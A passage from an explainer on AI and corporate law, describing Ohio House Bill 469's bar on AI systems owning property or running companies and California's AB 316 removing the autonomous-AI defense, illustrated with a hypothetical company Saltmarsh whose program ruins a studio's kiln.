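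House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. This would block an AIC-style company in Ohio, but a human manager could still approve whatever a program suggested. A company could also register in another state, whose law would normally govern its management.

### California's AB 316

California has regulated liability for harm caused by AI rather than who can run a company. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still raise other defenses, such as that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

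Suppose Saltmarsh's program gives a Californian studio a recipe that ruins its kiln. Saltmarsh could not escape liability by arguing that the program invented the recipe by itself, and neither could Ana if she had been careless in setting up the program. The law also covers the firm that developed the underlying AI model, which may be the only defendant with enough money to pay.

AB 316 does not remove limited liability. If Ana had done nothing wrong herself, the studio could recover only from Saltmarsh or another legally responsible defendant. It also does not require a company to have an owner or hold capital. If Saltmarsh had no owner and its account was empty, the studio would have to show that the model's developer, or the formation agent that put the program in charge, was at fault.
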